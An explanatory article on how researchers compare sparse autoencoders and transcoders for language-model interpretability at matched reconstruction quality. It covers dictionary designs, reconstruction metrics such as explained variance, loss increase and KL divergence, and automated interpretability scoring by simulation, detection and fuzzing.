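# Comparing sparse autoencoders and transcoders by interpretability at matched reconstruction quality

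## What the dictionaries are and why reconstruction must be held fixed

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks trained to rewrite the internal signals of a larger network, usually a language model, in units a person can understand. The units each one learns make up its dictionary. Both are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. There are several designs, and researchers often choose between them by scoring how understandable the units are and comparing scores at equal reconstruction quality, which means comparing dictionaries that reproduce the original signals equally well.

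A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has an activation vector, a list of numbers that holds what the model has computed about it so far. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which takes in a vector, passes it through a wide row of neurons and adds the result to the residual stream.

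### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short description fits such a neuron, and we can infer little from its activity about what the model has recognised.

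The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies in very small networks. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons and gives each feature its own direction in activation space, which is a particular weighted combination of neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so the extra features must overlap and interfere. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that this works well only if features are sparse, so that two overlapping ones seldom occur together. If a layer of n neurons reacts to far more than n features, the average neuron must react to more than one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates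 this with the phrase "social security". Several neurons respond to the phrase, and each also responds to many other inputs. Those other inputs differ from neuron to neuron, so the neurons' combined activation singles out the phrase, though none of them does so alone.

Elhage and colleagues only suspected superposition in real models, and their best evidence was that its predictions about polysemantic neurons matched what people had observed. Superposition is probably not the only cause of such neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8.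 If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors neurons that respond to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the model's architecture would not produce neurons that each respond to a single feature, so they decomposed the activations of a trained model instead.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector **x** with n entries, turns it into a much longer list of m numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds **x** from the few that are not. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder and decoder are

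$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the encoder matrix measures how strongly **x** points in some direction, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is itself a direction in activation space. The reconstruction adds up the columns that belong to the nonzero entries, each scaled by its entry, plus a constant vector. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only these matrices and constants, over billions of activation vectors, to minimise

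$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the entries of **f**, weighted by the coefficient λ. An SAE could lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every entry of **f** and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every column at length one.

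A latent is one learned unit of a dictionary. It has a direction in the decoder and an activation on each token, which is its entry in **f**(**x**). L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Width is the total number of latents, m. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on an MLP of 512 neurons and looked most closely at one of width 4,096. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Some latents die, meaning they stop activating during training, so the nominal width can overstate how many are in use. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own largest SAE, 7% were dead.

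For example, one latent in the 4,096-wide dictionary responds to Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is high. The neuron that tracks this latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

### How the designs set sparsity

Researchers want to limit L0, but a count provides no gradient for training. The L1 penalty does, but it penalizes large activations as well as numerous ones. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) shows the resulting bias, called shrinkage, using a single latent whose correct activation is 1. With λ = 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = ½, so the SAE outputs half the correct value even though it could have reconstructed the input perfectly. Most later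 designs separate choosing which latents are active from estimating how active they are.

| Design | How it sets sparsity |
|---|---|
| ReLU | An L1 penalty pushes all latent activations towards zero. |
| Gated | A separate gate decides which latents are active, and the L1 penalty falls on the gate alone. |
| JumpReLU | Each latent learns a threshold below which its activation becomes zero, under a penalty on L0 itself. |
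| TopK | Only the k largest latents on each token stay active. |
| BatchTopK | Only the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens survive, so the number per token varies. |
| Matryoshka | It borrows a sparsity rule, often BatchTopK, and adds nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activation alone. |

Researchers can choose L0 in advance with TopK and BatchTopK. Reaching a particular L0 with the penalty-based designs usually takes several training runs with different coefficients, although *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the JumpReLU SAE, also describes a version of its penalty that aims at a target L0.

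BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary widely between tokens, whereas TopK uses the same number for each. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that one BatchTopK dictionary used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It used the fewest on the markers that open a text, whose activations carry little information. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so the result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains.

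Matryoshka SAEs address a problem with wide dictionaries. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train nested groups of latents, from the first few up to the full dictionary, and require each group to reconstruct the activation as well as it can on its own. The early latents therefore have to cover general concepts, while later ones can specialise.

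### The transcoder

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different input and a different target. An SAE reads a vector and tries to reproduce that same vector. A transcoder reads the vector that enters a component of the model, usually an MLP, and tries to predict the vector that comes out:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

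Here **x** is the MLP's input and **ŷ** is the transcoder's output. As with SAEs, a TopK rule can replace the penalty. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe the transcoder as a wider, sparsely active MLP that stands in for the original, densely active one. They wanted to use it to trace circuits, the chains of computation behind a particular behaviour. Circuits are hard to trace through an MLP because a direction found by an SAE typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In a transcoder, the path from input to output runs through only a few latents.

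Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, make the same point in criticizing SAEs, which compress an intermediate vector without modeling what the component does. They also propose the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from input to output that bypasses the latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses ordinary transcoders with 163,840 latents each for the Qwen-3 language models. It distinguishes them from cross-layer transcoders, which also predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs.

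The natural SAE to compare with a transcoder is one trained on the MLP's output, because both dictionaries then approximate the same vector and their errors are in the same units. Paulo and colleagues set up their experiments this way. The tasks still differ, since the SAE receives that vector as its input and only has to compress it, while the transcoder has to compute it from the MLP's input.

### What sparsity costs

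For a given training method and width, making an SAE sparser typically reduces its fidelity, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues write in the JumpReLU paper. With fewer active latents, the decoder has fewer directions to add together on each token, so its reconstruction leaves out more of the vector. Cunningham and colleagues found that a larger sparsity coefficient lowered reconstruction accuracy in their own dictionaries.

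Sparser latents, on the other hand, tend to be easier to describe. The average latent is active on a fraction of tokens equal to L0 divided by width. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, that is one token in 1,024 if L0 is 32, and one in 512 if L0 is 64. When a latent fires less often, its description has fewer contexts to cover. When Gao and colleagues tried to explain latents by short token patterns, the easiest to capture generally came from dictionaries with many latents in total and few active at once.

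Results from Paulo and colleagues show this tradeoff. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and tested how well a second language model could tell from a written explanation where a latent is active. When k rose from 32 to 64, scores fell from 74.6% to 71.8% on one such test, fuzzing, and from 70.2% to 67.2% on another, detection. But the SAEs did less damage to the model's predictions, increasing its loss by 0.79% instead of 1.10%. However, scores on a third test, simulation, which they ran on only 50 latents, rose slightly, and the fuzzing and detection scores of skip transcoders on the same model did not fall.

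An interpretability score is an average over a dictionary's latents. It excludes the reconstruction error, which contains whatever the latents fail to capture and which Paulo and colleagues, following earlier work, call "dark matter". A dictionary can therefore score higher by leaving out patterns that are hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 latents score 85% and another 200, which respond to diffuse and awkward patterns, score 55%. The average is 79%. A second dictionary with only the 800 easy latents scores 85%, although it explains nothing more than the first and leaves the awkward patterns in the error. At the extreme, a dictionary whose only working latent is the one for Arabic script would score very well and leave more than 99% of the text unexplained. To guard against this, Bricken and colleagues' criteria for a good decomposition include that the units together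 explain a significant portion of what the layer does, as well as that people can interpret when each unit is active and what effects it has.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly and still give no insight into how the model represents anything. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), who tested more than 200 SAEs on their benchmark *SAEBench*, give the example of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. It would have one latent for every activation vector the model could produce, with exactly that vector's direction and size, so a single latent would fire on each token and reconstruct the activation perfectly. The dictionary would be a lookup table, with no latents shared between different activations. Gao and colleagues had raised the same case a year earlier and called such an autoencoder "completely structure-less and uninteresting". An interpretability score might not reveal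 the problem either, because a latent that fires in only one context can be very easy to describe.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe two ways an SAE can use fewer active latents. It can learn one latent for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle", or it can keep a latent for words that begin with E inactive on "Elephant" because a more specific latent covers that word. Both changes improve sparsity without worsening reconstruction, but they misrepresent the model if it handles the general concepts separately.

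Perfect reconstruction is also easy when L0 is high, and Gao and colleagues note that it becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the dimension of the activation. For example, an MLP's own neurons are a dictionary that reproduces the layer's activations without error, but they are the polysemantic units that the method was meant to replace.

### The question and its two axes

The useful question is therefore which design has latents that are easier to describe, among dictionaries that reproduce the model's activations equally well. Researchers answer it by plotting each trained dictionary as a point, with its interpretability score on one axis and its reconstruction quality on the other. To compute the interpretability score, they give a language model a written explanation of a latent, have it predict where the latent is active, score its accuracy, and average the scores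 over a sample of latents. They measure reconstruction quality either as the error in the activations themselves or as the loss increase, which is how much the next-token prediction loss of the model being studied rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

Dictionaries of one design, trained at different sparsities, give a curve of interpretability score against reconstruction quality. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, plot each width in its own panel, using dictionaries with 32, 64 and, at most widths, 128 active latents, and average each dictionary's score over about 500 latents. A design's frontier is the best score it reaches at each level of reconstruction. To match two designs, we compare their frontiers at the same level. One design may score higher at every level the experiment covered, but if the frontiers cross, which design scores higher depends on how much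 reconstruction error the user will accept.

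## Measuring reconstruction: activation error and damage to the model's predictions

Activation error and loss increase tend to rank dictionaries of the same design similarly, but they can rank different designs in opposite orders. The result of a matched comparison can therefore depend on which measure is used for matching.

### Error in the activations

Write **y** for the target vector and **ŷ** for the reconstruction. The target is the SAE's own input or, for a transcoder, the MLP's output. The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared distance between **y** and **ŷ**, averaged over tokens. It depends on how large the model's activations are, so it means little without a reference. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a trivial reconstruction that gives the average activation, **ȳ**, on every token. This ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained, and explained variance is what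 remains:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{y} - \bar{\mathbf{y}} \rVert_2^2}$$

If the activations have a variance of 50 and the MSE is 10, explained variance is 80%.

Two papers can report different values for the same dictionary because they average differently. Gao and colleagues first scale every activation to length one, so tokens with large activations count no more than others. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) predict vectors in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, they calculate the explained variance for each coordinate and average the results. Suppose a vector has two coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and a dictionary reproduces the first perfectly and captures none of the second. The formula above gives 99%, but the average over coordinates is 50%.

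### Damage to the predictions

The other measure uses the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Its unit is the nat. The loss increase is

$$\Delta H = H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$$

where H_orig is the loss of the unmodified model and H* is the loss with the reconstruction in place. To find H* for a transcoder, Dunefsky and colleagues replace the whole MLP with it.

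The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it can miss changes in the rest of the prediction. Suppose the original and the modified model both give that token 40%, but they favor different alternatives. The loss increase is zero, although the predictions differ. Many papers therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original distribution P and the modified distribution Q:

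$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues turn the loss into a score that is 1 for a perfect reconstruction:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

The new term, H₀, is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Suppose the original loss is 2 nats, the loss with the dictionary is 3, and the loss with the activation zeroed is 13. The score is (3 − 13)/(2 − 13), or 91%. But the dictionary has raised the loss by 1 nat, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has fallen from about 14% to 5%.

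The score looks high because zeroing the activation does so much harm. It can be rewritten as 1 − ΔH/(H₀ − H_orig), which divides the loss increase ΔH by the increase from zeroing, 11 nats in this example. Two dictionaries with loss increases of 0.1 and 0.3 nats would score 99.1% and 97.3%, although the second does three times as much damage. If zeroing raised the loss by only 1 nat, as it might for a single MLP, the same increases would give 90% and 70%. At one place in one model, the score always ranks dictionaries by loss increase, lowest first, but it can make dictionaries with very different loss increases look matched.

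A different baseline also changes the score. If replacing the activation with its average instead of zeros raised the loss only to 8, the dictionary that scored 91% would score 83%.

Gao and colleagues report an example of this problem in their largest SAE on GPT-4. The SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss by this formula, but GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicts only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They consider equivalent compute a more natural scale, but it requires a curve relating loss to compute for comparable models, which can be hard to obtain.

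### Why the two measures can disagree

Squared error treats all directions alike, but the model's later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. For a small error **e** = **ŷ** − **y**, the KL divergence is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{e}^{\top} F\, \mathbf{e}$$

where the matrix F, known as the Fisher information, records how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Suppose F gives the first coordinate a weight of 100 and the second a weight of 1. A dictionary that misses the second coordinate by 2 has four times the squared error of one that misses the first by 1, but it does only a twenty-fifth of the damage.

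Among SAEs of one design, the choice between the two measures rarely matters. Gao and colleagues varied only the width, at fixed L0, and found that the increase in loss followed a clean power law in MSE. But on GPT-2 small, with L0 at 128, TopK SAEs damaged the predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions did at the same MSE, so matching a TopK and a ReLU SAE on MSE does not match them on loss.

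The disagreement is larger when training itself targets the predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared ordinary SAEs, which minimize activation error, with end-to-end SAEs, which minimize the KL divergence between the model's original and modified predictions. A variant of the end-to-end SAE also minimizes activation error at all later layers. At equal L0, between 50 and 300, both end-to-end designs had less than 45% of the ordinary SAEs' loss increase. Braun and colleagues then examined three SAEs with similar loss increases, all trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layer 6:

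| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and activation error at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The first two SAEs do almost the same damage to the model's predictions, but the end-to-end SAE makes the activations at each later layer differ much more from the originals. The two SAEs are therefore matched on loss increase but far apart on activation error.

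Which measure is better depends on what the dictionary should explain. Braun and colleagues argue that an explanation of a network should account for its performance, and that an SAE trained on MSE may waste capacity on patterns that hardly affect the output. But they acknowledge that an end-to-end SAE may reach the right output by a different path through the later layers than the original model takes, which a low loss increase cannot rule out. They proposed the variant to address this problem, and its activation errors in the later layers were extremely similar to those of the ordinary SAE.

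*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes training an SAE on MSE as usual, then briefly fine-tuning it on MSE and KL divergence together, with the KL term scaled so that the two contribute equally. This takes less compute than full end-to-end training and, according to the paper, achieves slightly larger gains without substantially worsening either measure.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions as language models get larger. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports that explained variance at a fixed sparsity can look better in larger models because the variance of their activations grows, even as the SAE preserves their predictions less well. The evidence comes mainly from SAEs on the middle layers, and the log does not present the result as a scaling law or a limit on interpretability.

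Explained variance may also be uninformative for researchers who want to use latents to predict the model's behavior. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examines how well the effects of latents explain behavior when several are combined. Across six SAEs at one location in Gemma-3 1B, unexplained variance had almost no rank correlation with two measures of error in such explanations, with coefficients between −0.11 and 0.03 for three tasks.

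### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) tested whether the direction of an SAE's error makes it unusually harmful. Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals. At every layer, the reconstructions increased both KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, and shrinkage did not explain the gap.

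The size of the gap depends on what counts as a random error. Gurnee chose random points with every direction equally likely, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Many of the random errors may therefore have been along directions that the model hardly uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the test with two more realistic baselines. One used the direction of the difference between two real activations, neither of which was the activation being tested. The other used two artificial vectors drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

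Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the original gap, but it mostly closed when they used the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs at various sparsities did nearly the same damage as the covariance-matched errors. But results varied considerably between layers, so Engels and colleagues overstate this slightly when they write that the effect disappears. In GPT-2 small, an SAE error seems about as harmful as a realistic change of the same length, and more harmful than uniform noise. Two dictionaries with equal MSE can still do different amounts of damage, because their errors can point in different directions.

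Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the direction of each SAE's error and recorded how the model's predictions changed. For ordinary SAEs, the change resembled that from the covariance-matched baseline. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed small up to a distance of about 50 (two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average) and then rose sharply. The end-to-end SAEs had large errors, but in directions that had little effect on the model's predictions over that range.

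### When two dictionaries share an axis

Two dictionaries can be compared at equal reconstruction only if they have the same target and their outputs replace the same vector in the model. An SAE trained on an MLP's output and a transcoder of that MLP meet both conditions, and replacing the MLP's output leaves the rest of the residual stream at that point intact. The conditions also hold in the Pythia models, where the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel. The transcoder's input then excludes the output of the same layer's attention, but its target is still what the MLP adds. A skip transcoder also has this target, though part of its reconstruction comes from a linear path with no latents to interpret.

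Reconstruction scores for a residual-stream SAE and a transcoder are not directly comparable, because the SAE has to reproduce the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added to it, while the transcoder has to reproduce only one MLP's output. If the residual stream has a variance of 100 and the MLP's output has a variance of 5, then at 90% explained variance the SAE leaves an error of 10 and the transcoder leaves an error of 0.5. Loss recovered does not make them comparable either, because zeroing the residual stream removes all that the model has computed for the token, while zeroing one MLP's output removes a single contribution. The plain loss increase is in nats for both, but it still compares the effect of replacing the whole stream with the effect of replacing one part.

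When Dunefsky and colleagues compared the interpretability of SAE and transcoder latents by hand, they used SAEs trained on the MLP's input so that both encoders would take the same kind of vector as input. That makes sense for judging when latents are active, but the SAE's squared error is measured on the MLP's input and the transcoder's on the MLP's output. A researcher could pass the SAE's reconstruction through the original MLP and compare the result with the true output. The errors would then be in the same units, but the original MLP would be doing the computation that the transcoder has to learn.

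### Text, special tokens and layers

Reconstruction scores also depend on the text used to measure them. SAEBench measures loss recovered on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, but Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on another dataset, the Pile, with contexts of 1,024 tokens. Engels and colleagues discard the first 200 tokens of each context because earlier work found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This rule would exclude every token in SAEBench's test and in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, who used 64-token contexts. Scores from such short passages probably overstate how well a dictionary reconstructs long documents.

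SAEBench excludes the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text or pad it, since some SAEs were not trained on them. Including these tokens can distort explained variance if their activations are unusually large. Suppose one token in a 128-token passage has a squared distance of 1,000 from the average activation, and the other 127 each have a squared distance of 1. That token accounts for 89% of the variance, so a dictionary that reproduced only that token would score 89%. Scores for two designs are comparable only if both exclude the same tokens.

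Lee and Heimersheim's results show that the model's sensitivity to errors varies with depth. Gao and colleagues placed their SAEs three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, while SAEBench uses middle layers of its larger model, Gemma-2-2B. A loss increase of 0.1 nats at one of these locations is therefore not equivalent to the same increase at another. The ranking of designs may be more stable across layers, since Braun and colleagues obtained qualitatively similar results at layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small.

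### What the error contains

The error seems to be more than noise, so a dictionary loses something by leaving it out. Engels and colleagues tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by fitting a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the activation. On held-out activations, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The predicted error pointed in a noticeably different direction from the activation, so the map was not simply correcting for shrinkage. The SAEs seem to mostly fail to learn whole subspaces of the activations.

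The linear map divides the error into a part it can predict and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers, the linear part shrank as the SAEs became wider, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. Engels and colleagues infer that the features an SAE has not yet learned lie mainly in the linear part, and that a wider SAE can learn them. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat with width, but they had few SAEs for those layers.

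Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error, choosing an SAE whose two error parts were about the same size. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained on the linear part and 59% on the nonlinear part. The latents from the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. So the error includes patterns that latents could describe, along with others that are harder to describe. Both parts affect the model, since adding either one back to the reconstruction recovered the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

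Engels and colleagues found that a better encoder hardly changed the nonlinear part of the error. They kept each SAE's decoder and used a search procedure to choose the active latents for each token, with the same number active as before. This lowered total unexplained variance by 3 to 5%. They also found that widening an SAE reduces its error, but the tokens it reconstructs poorly stay mostly the same.

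Gao and colleagues had already found signs of such a limit. The curve they fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs includes an error term that does not shrink as width increases. Their published coefficients put this error at about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. These figures extrapolate far beyond the widths they trained, but they suggest that a very sparse SAE cannot reach some levels of reconstruction at any size. Gao and colleagues speculated that the remaining error might come from unstructured noise in the activations.

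Discarding some of the error may even improve the model's predictions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions give a lower loss than the original activations do. The paper splits the error into a part that bears on the model's prediction and a part orthogonal to it. Adding the orthogonal part back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33 nats. This differs from the proportional harm that Engels and colleagues measured, but they split the error by whether a linear map could predict it, not by its relation to the output. A model that predicts better with the SAE in place also no longer behaves like the original. KL divergence measures that change as error, whereas the loss increase becomes negative, so the reconstruction scores better than a perfect one would.

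## Scoring interpretability with language models

The interpretability score, like reconstruction quality, depends on how researchers measure it. Changing the test examples can change the score as much as making a large change to the dictionary.

### From activations to an average score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for explaining and scoring latents. Its steps are:

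1. **Collect activations.** The researchers run the model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens of text, in passages of 256 tokens, and record where each latent is active.
2. **Sample examples.** For each latent, they select 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it is active.
3. **Explain.** A language model called the explainer reads the excerpts, with markers around the active tokens and a list of their activations, and writes a short description of what they have in common.
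4. **Predict.** A language model called the scorer reads the description and a new set of excerpts, and predicts where the latent is active.
5. **Score and average.** Comparing the predictions with the real activations gives a score for the latent. The average over a sample of latents is the dictionary's score.

The pipeline cannot score a latent that is almost never active in the collected text. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for the language model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of latents per layer were active fewer than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. With 16,000 latents, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times, so a wider dictionary's score can leave out a larger share of its latents. These shares also depend on the text. On the Pile, which is closer to these SAEs' training data, 15% of the wider SAEs' latents were active fewer than 200 times, and 1%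 were never active.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method now called simulation. The scorer reads an explanation and a passage and predicts how strongly the neuron or latent activates on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations, a, and the predicted ones, s:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

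The sums run over tokens, and the bars denote averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions are an exact increasing linear function of the real activations, and a score of 0 means that there is no linear relation. Suppose a latent is active on one token out of ten, and the scorer predicts equal activity on only that token and one other. The correlation is 0.67, so a single false prediction lowers the score by a third.

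OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Most explanations scored poorly, although over 1,000 neurons reached at least 0.8. SAE latents can have low simulation scores too. Paulo and colleagues tested 100 latents and found a median of about 0.3, whereas their median scores for detection and fuzzing are usually around 75%. The scales are different, and a dictionary's simulation score is a poor guide to its scores on the other tests.

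Researchers usually run simulation only on passages where the latent is active, mixing those with the highest activations and a random selection. This tests an explanation's recall (how much of the activating text it identifies) better than its precision (how well it excludes other text). EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "don't stop" is too narrow. If every test passage contains "don't stop" or "won't stop" and no other use of "stop", a scorer with the broad explanation will pick out exactly the right tokens, and the test won't reveal that the explanation wrongly predicts activation on "stop the car".

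### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues instead treat an explanation as a classifier that separates text where the latent is active from text where it is not. They argue that because a latent is inactive on nearly every token, predicting whether it is active should capture most of the variation in its activations, even without predicting how strong they are.

In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five unmarked excerpts, and judges whether each excerpt activates the latent. It does not have to find the activating token. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether the explanation fits every marked token. If the latent is active in an excerpt, the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. Otherwise, random tokens are marked in the same proportion, according to Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of latents and their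 scores.

The test set for each latent has 100 excerpts where it is active, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 where it is inactive. Guessing therefore gives 50%. Neuronpedia calculates the fuzzing score as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scorer's accuracy on active excerpts and its accuracy on inactive ones. With equal numbers of each, this equals ordinary accuracy.

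| | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scorer sees | Explanation and a passage | Explanation and five excerpts | Explanation and five excerpts with marked tokens |
| What it outputs | An activation for every token | Yes or no for each excerpt | Yes or no for each excerpt's marks |
| Score | Pearson correlation | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Chance level | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Median for random explanations | −0.02 | 51% | 51% |
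| Cost per 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B | $3,600 or $18,700 | $588 | $676 |

Simulation can predict all tokens at once or one at a time. The first form is cheaper, but it needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, which the providers of the leading closed models do not release. Scorer quality also affects how the methods compare, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama but similar detection and fuzzing scores. Based on Paulo and colleagues' estimates for 100 excerpts per latent, scoring 500 latents would cost about $3 using detection or fuzzing with Llama, and about $1,100 using token-by-token simulation with Claude. This may be why *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* used simulation on only 50 latents.

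A TopK SAE with random weights had median scores of 55% on fuzzing and 54% on detection, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. These scores are a more realistic baseline than 50% for comparing trained dictionaries.

The explainer and scorer also affect the score. Replacing Llama 3.1 70B with the 8B version in either role lowered the median fuzzing score from 76% to 70%. Giving the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised it from 73% to 76%, as large a difference as Paulo and colleagues found between SAEs with 16,000 and 131,000 latents. Scores for two dictionaries are comparable only if they come from the same explainer, scorer, prompts and number of examples.

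Better explanation methods can raise scores further without any change to the dictionary. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to an explanation and then revised it using the neuron's activations on them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) similarly have an agent propose competing explanations and test them on targeted prompts. They report improvements over explanations written in one attempt. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead change the format of explanations, replacing free text with a structured language. The resulting descriptions are shorter and more consistent than free-text ones, and just as accurate.

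### How far the methods agree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations with each method and measured how similarly the methods ranked them. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and 0.44 between simulation and detection. Fuzzing and simulation both depend on identifying the right tokens, while detection depends on recognizing the right kind of passage.

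The same explanation can score well on one method and poorly on another. One explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection. The scorer recognized the right verbs when they were marked, but such verbs are so common that it could not use the explanation to tell which passages activate the latent. Another explanation, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 97% on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to tell marked addresses from other marked text. It scored 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts of the address activate the latent.

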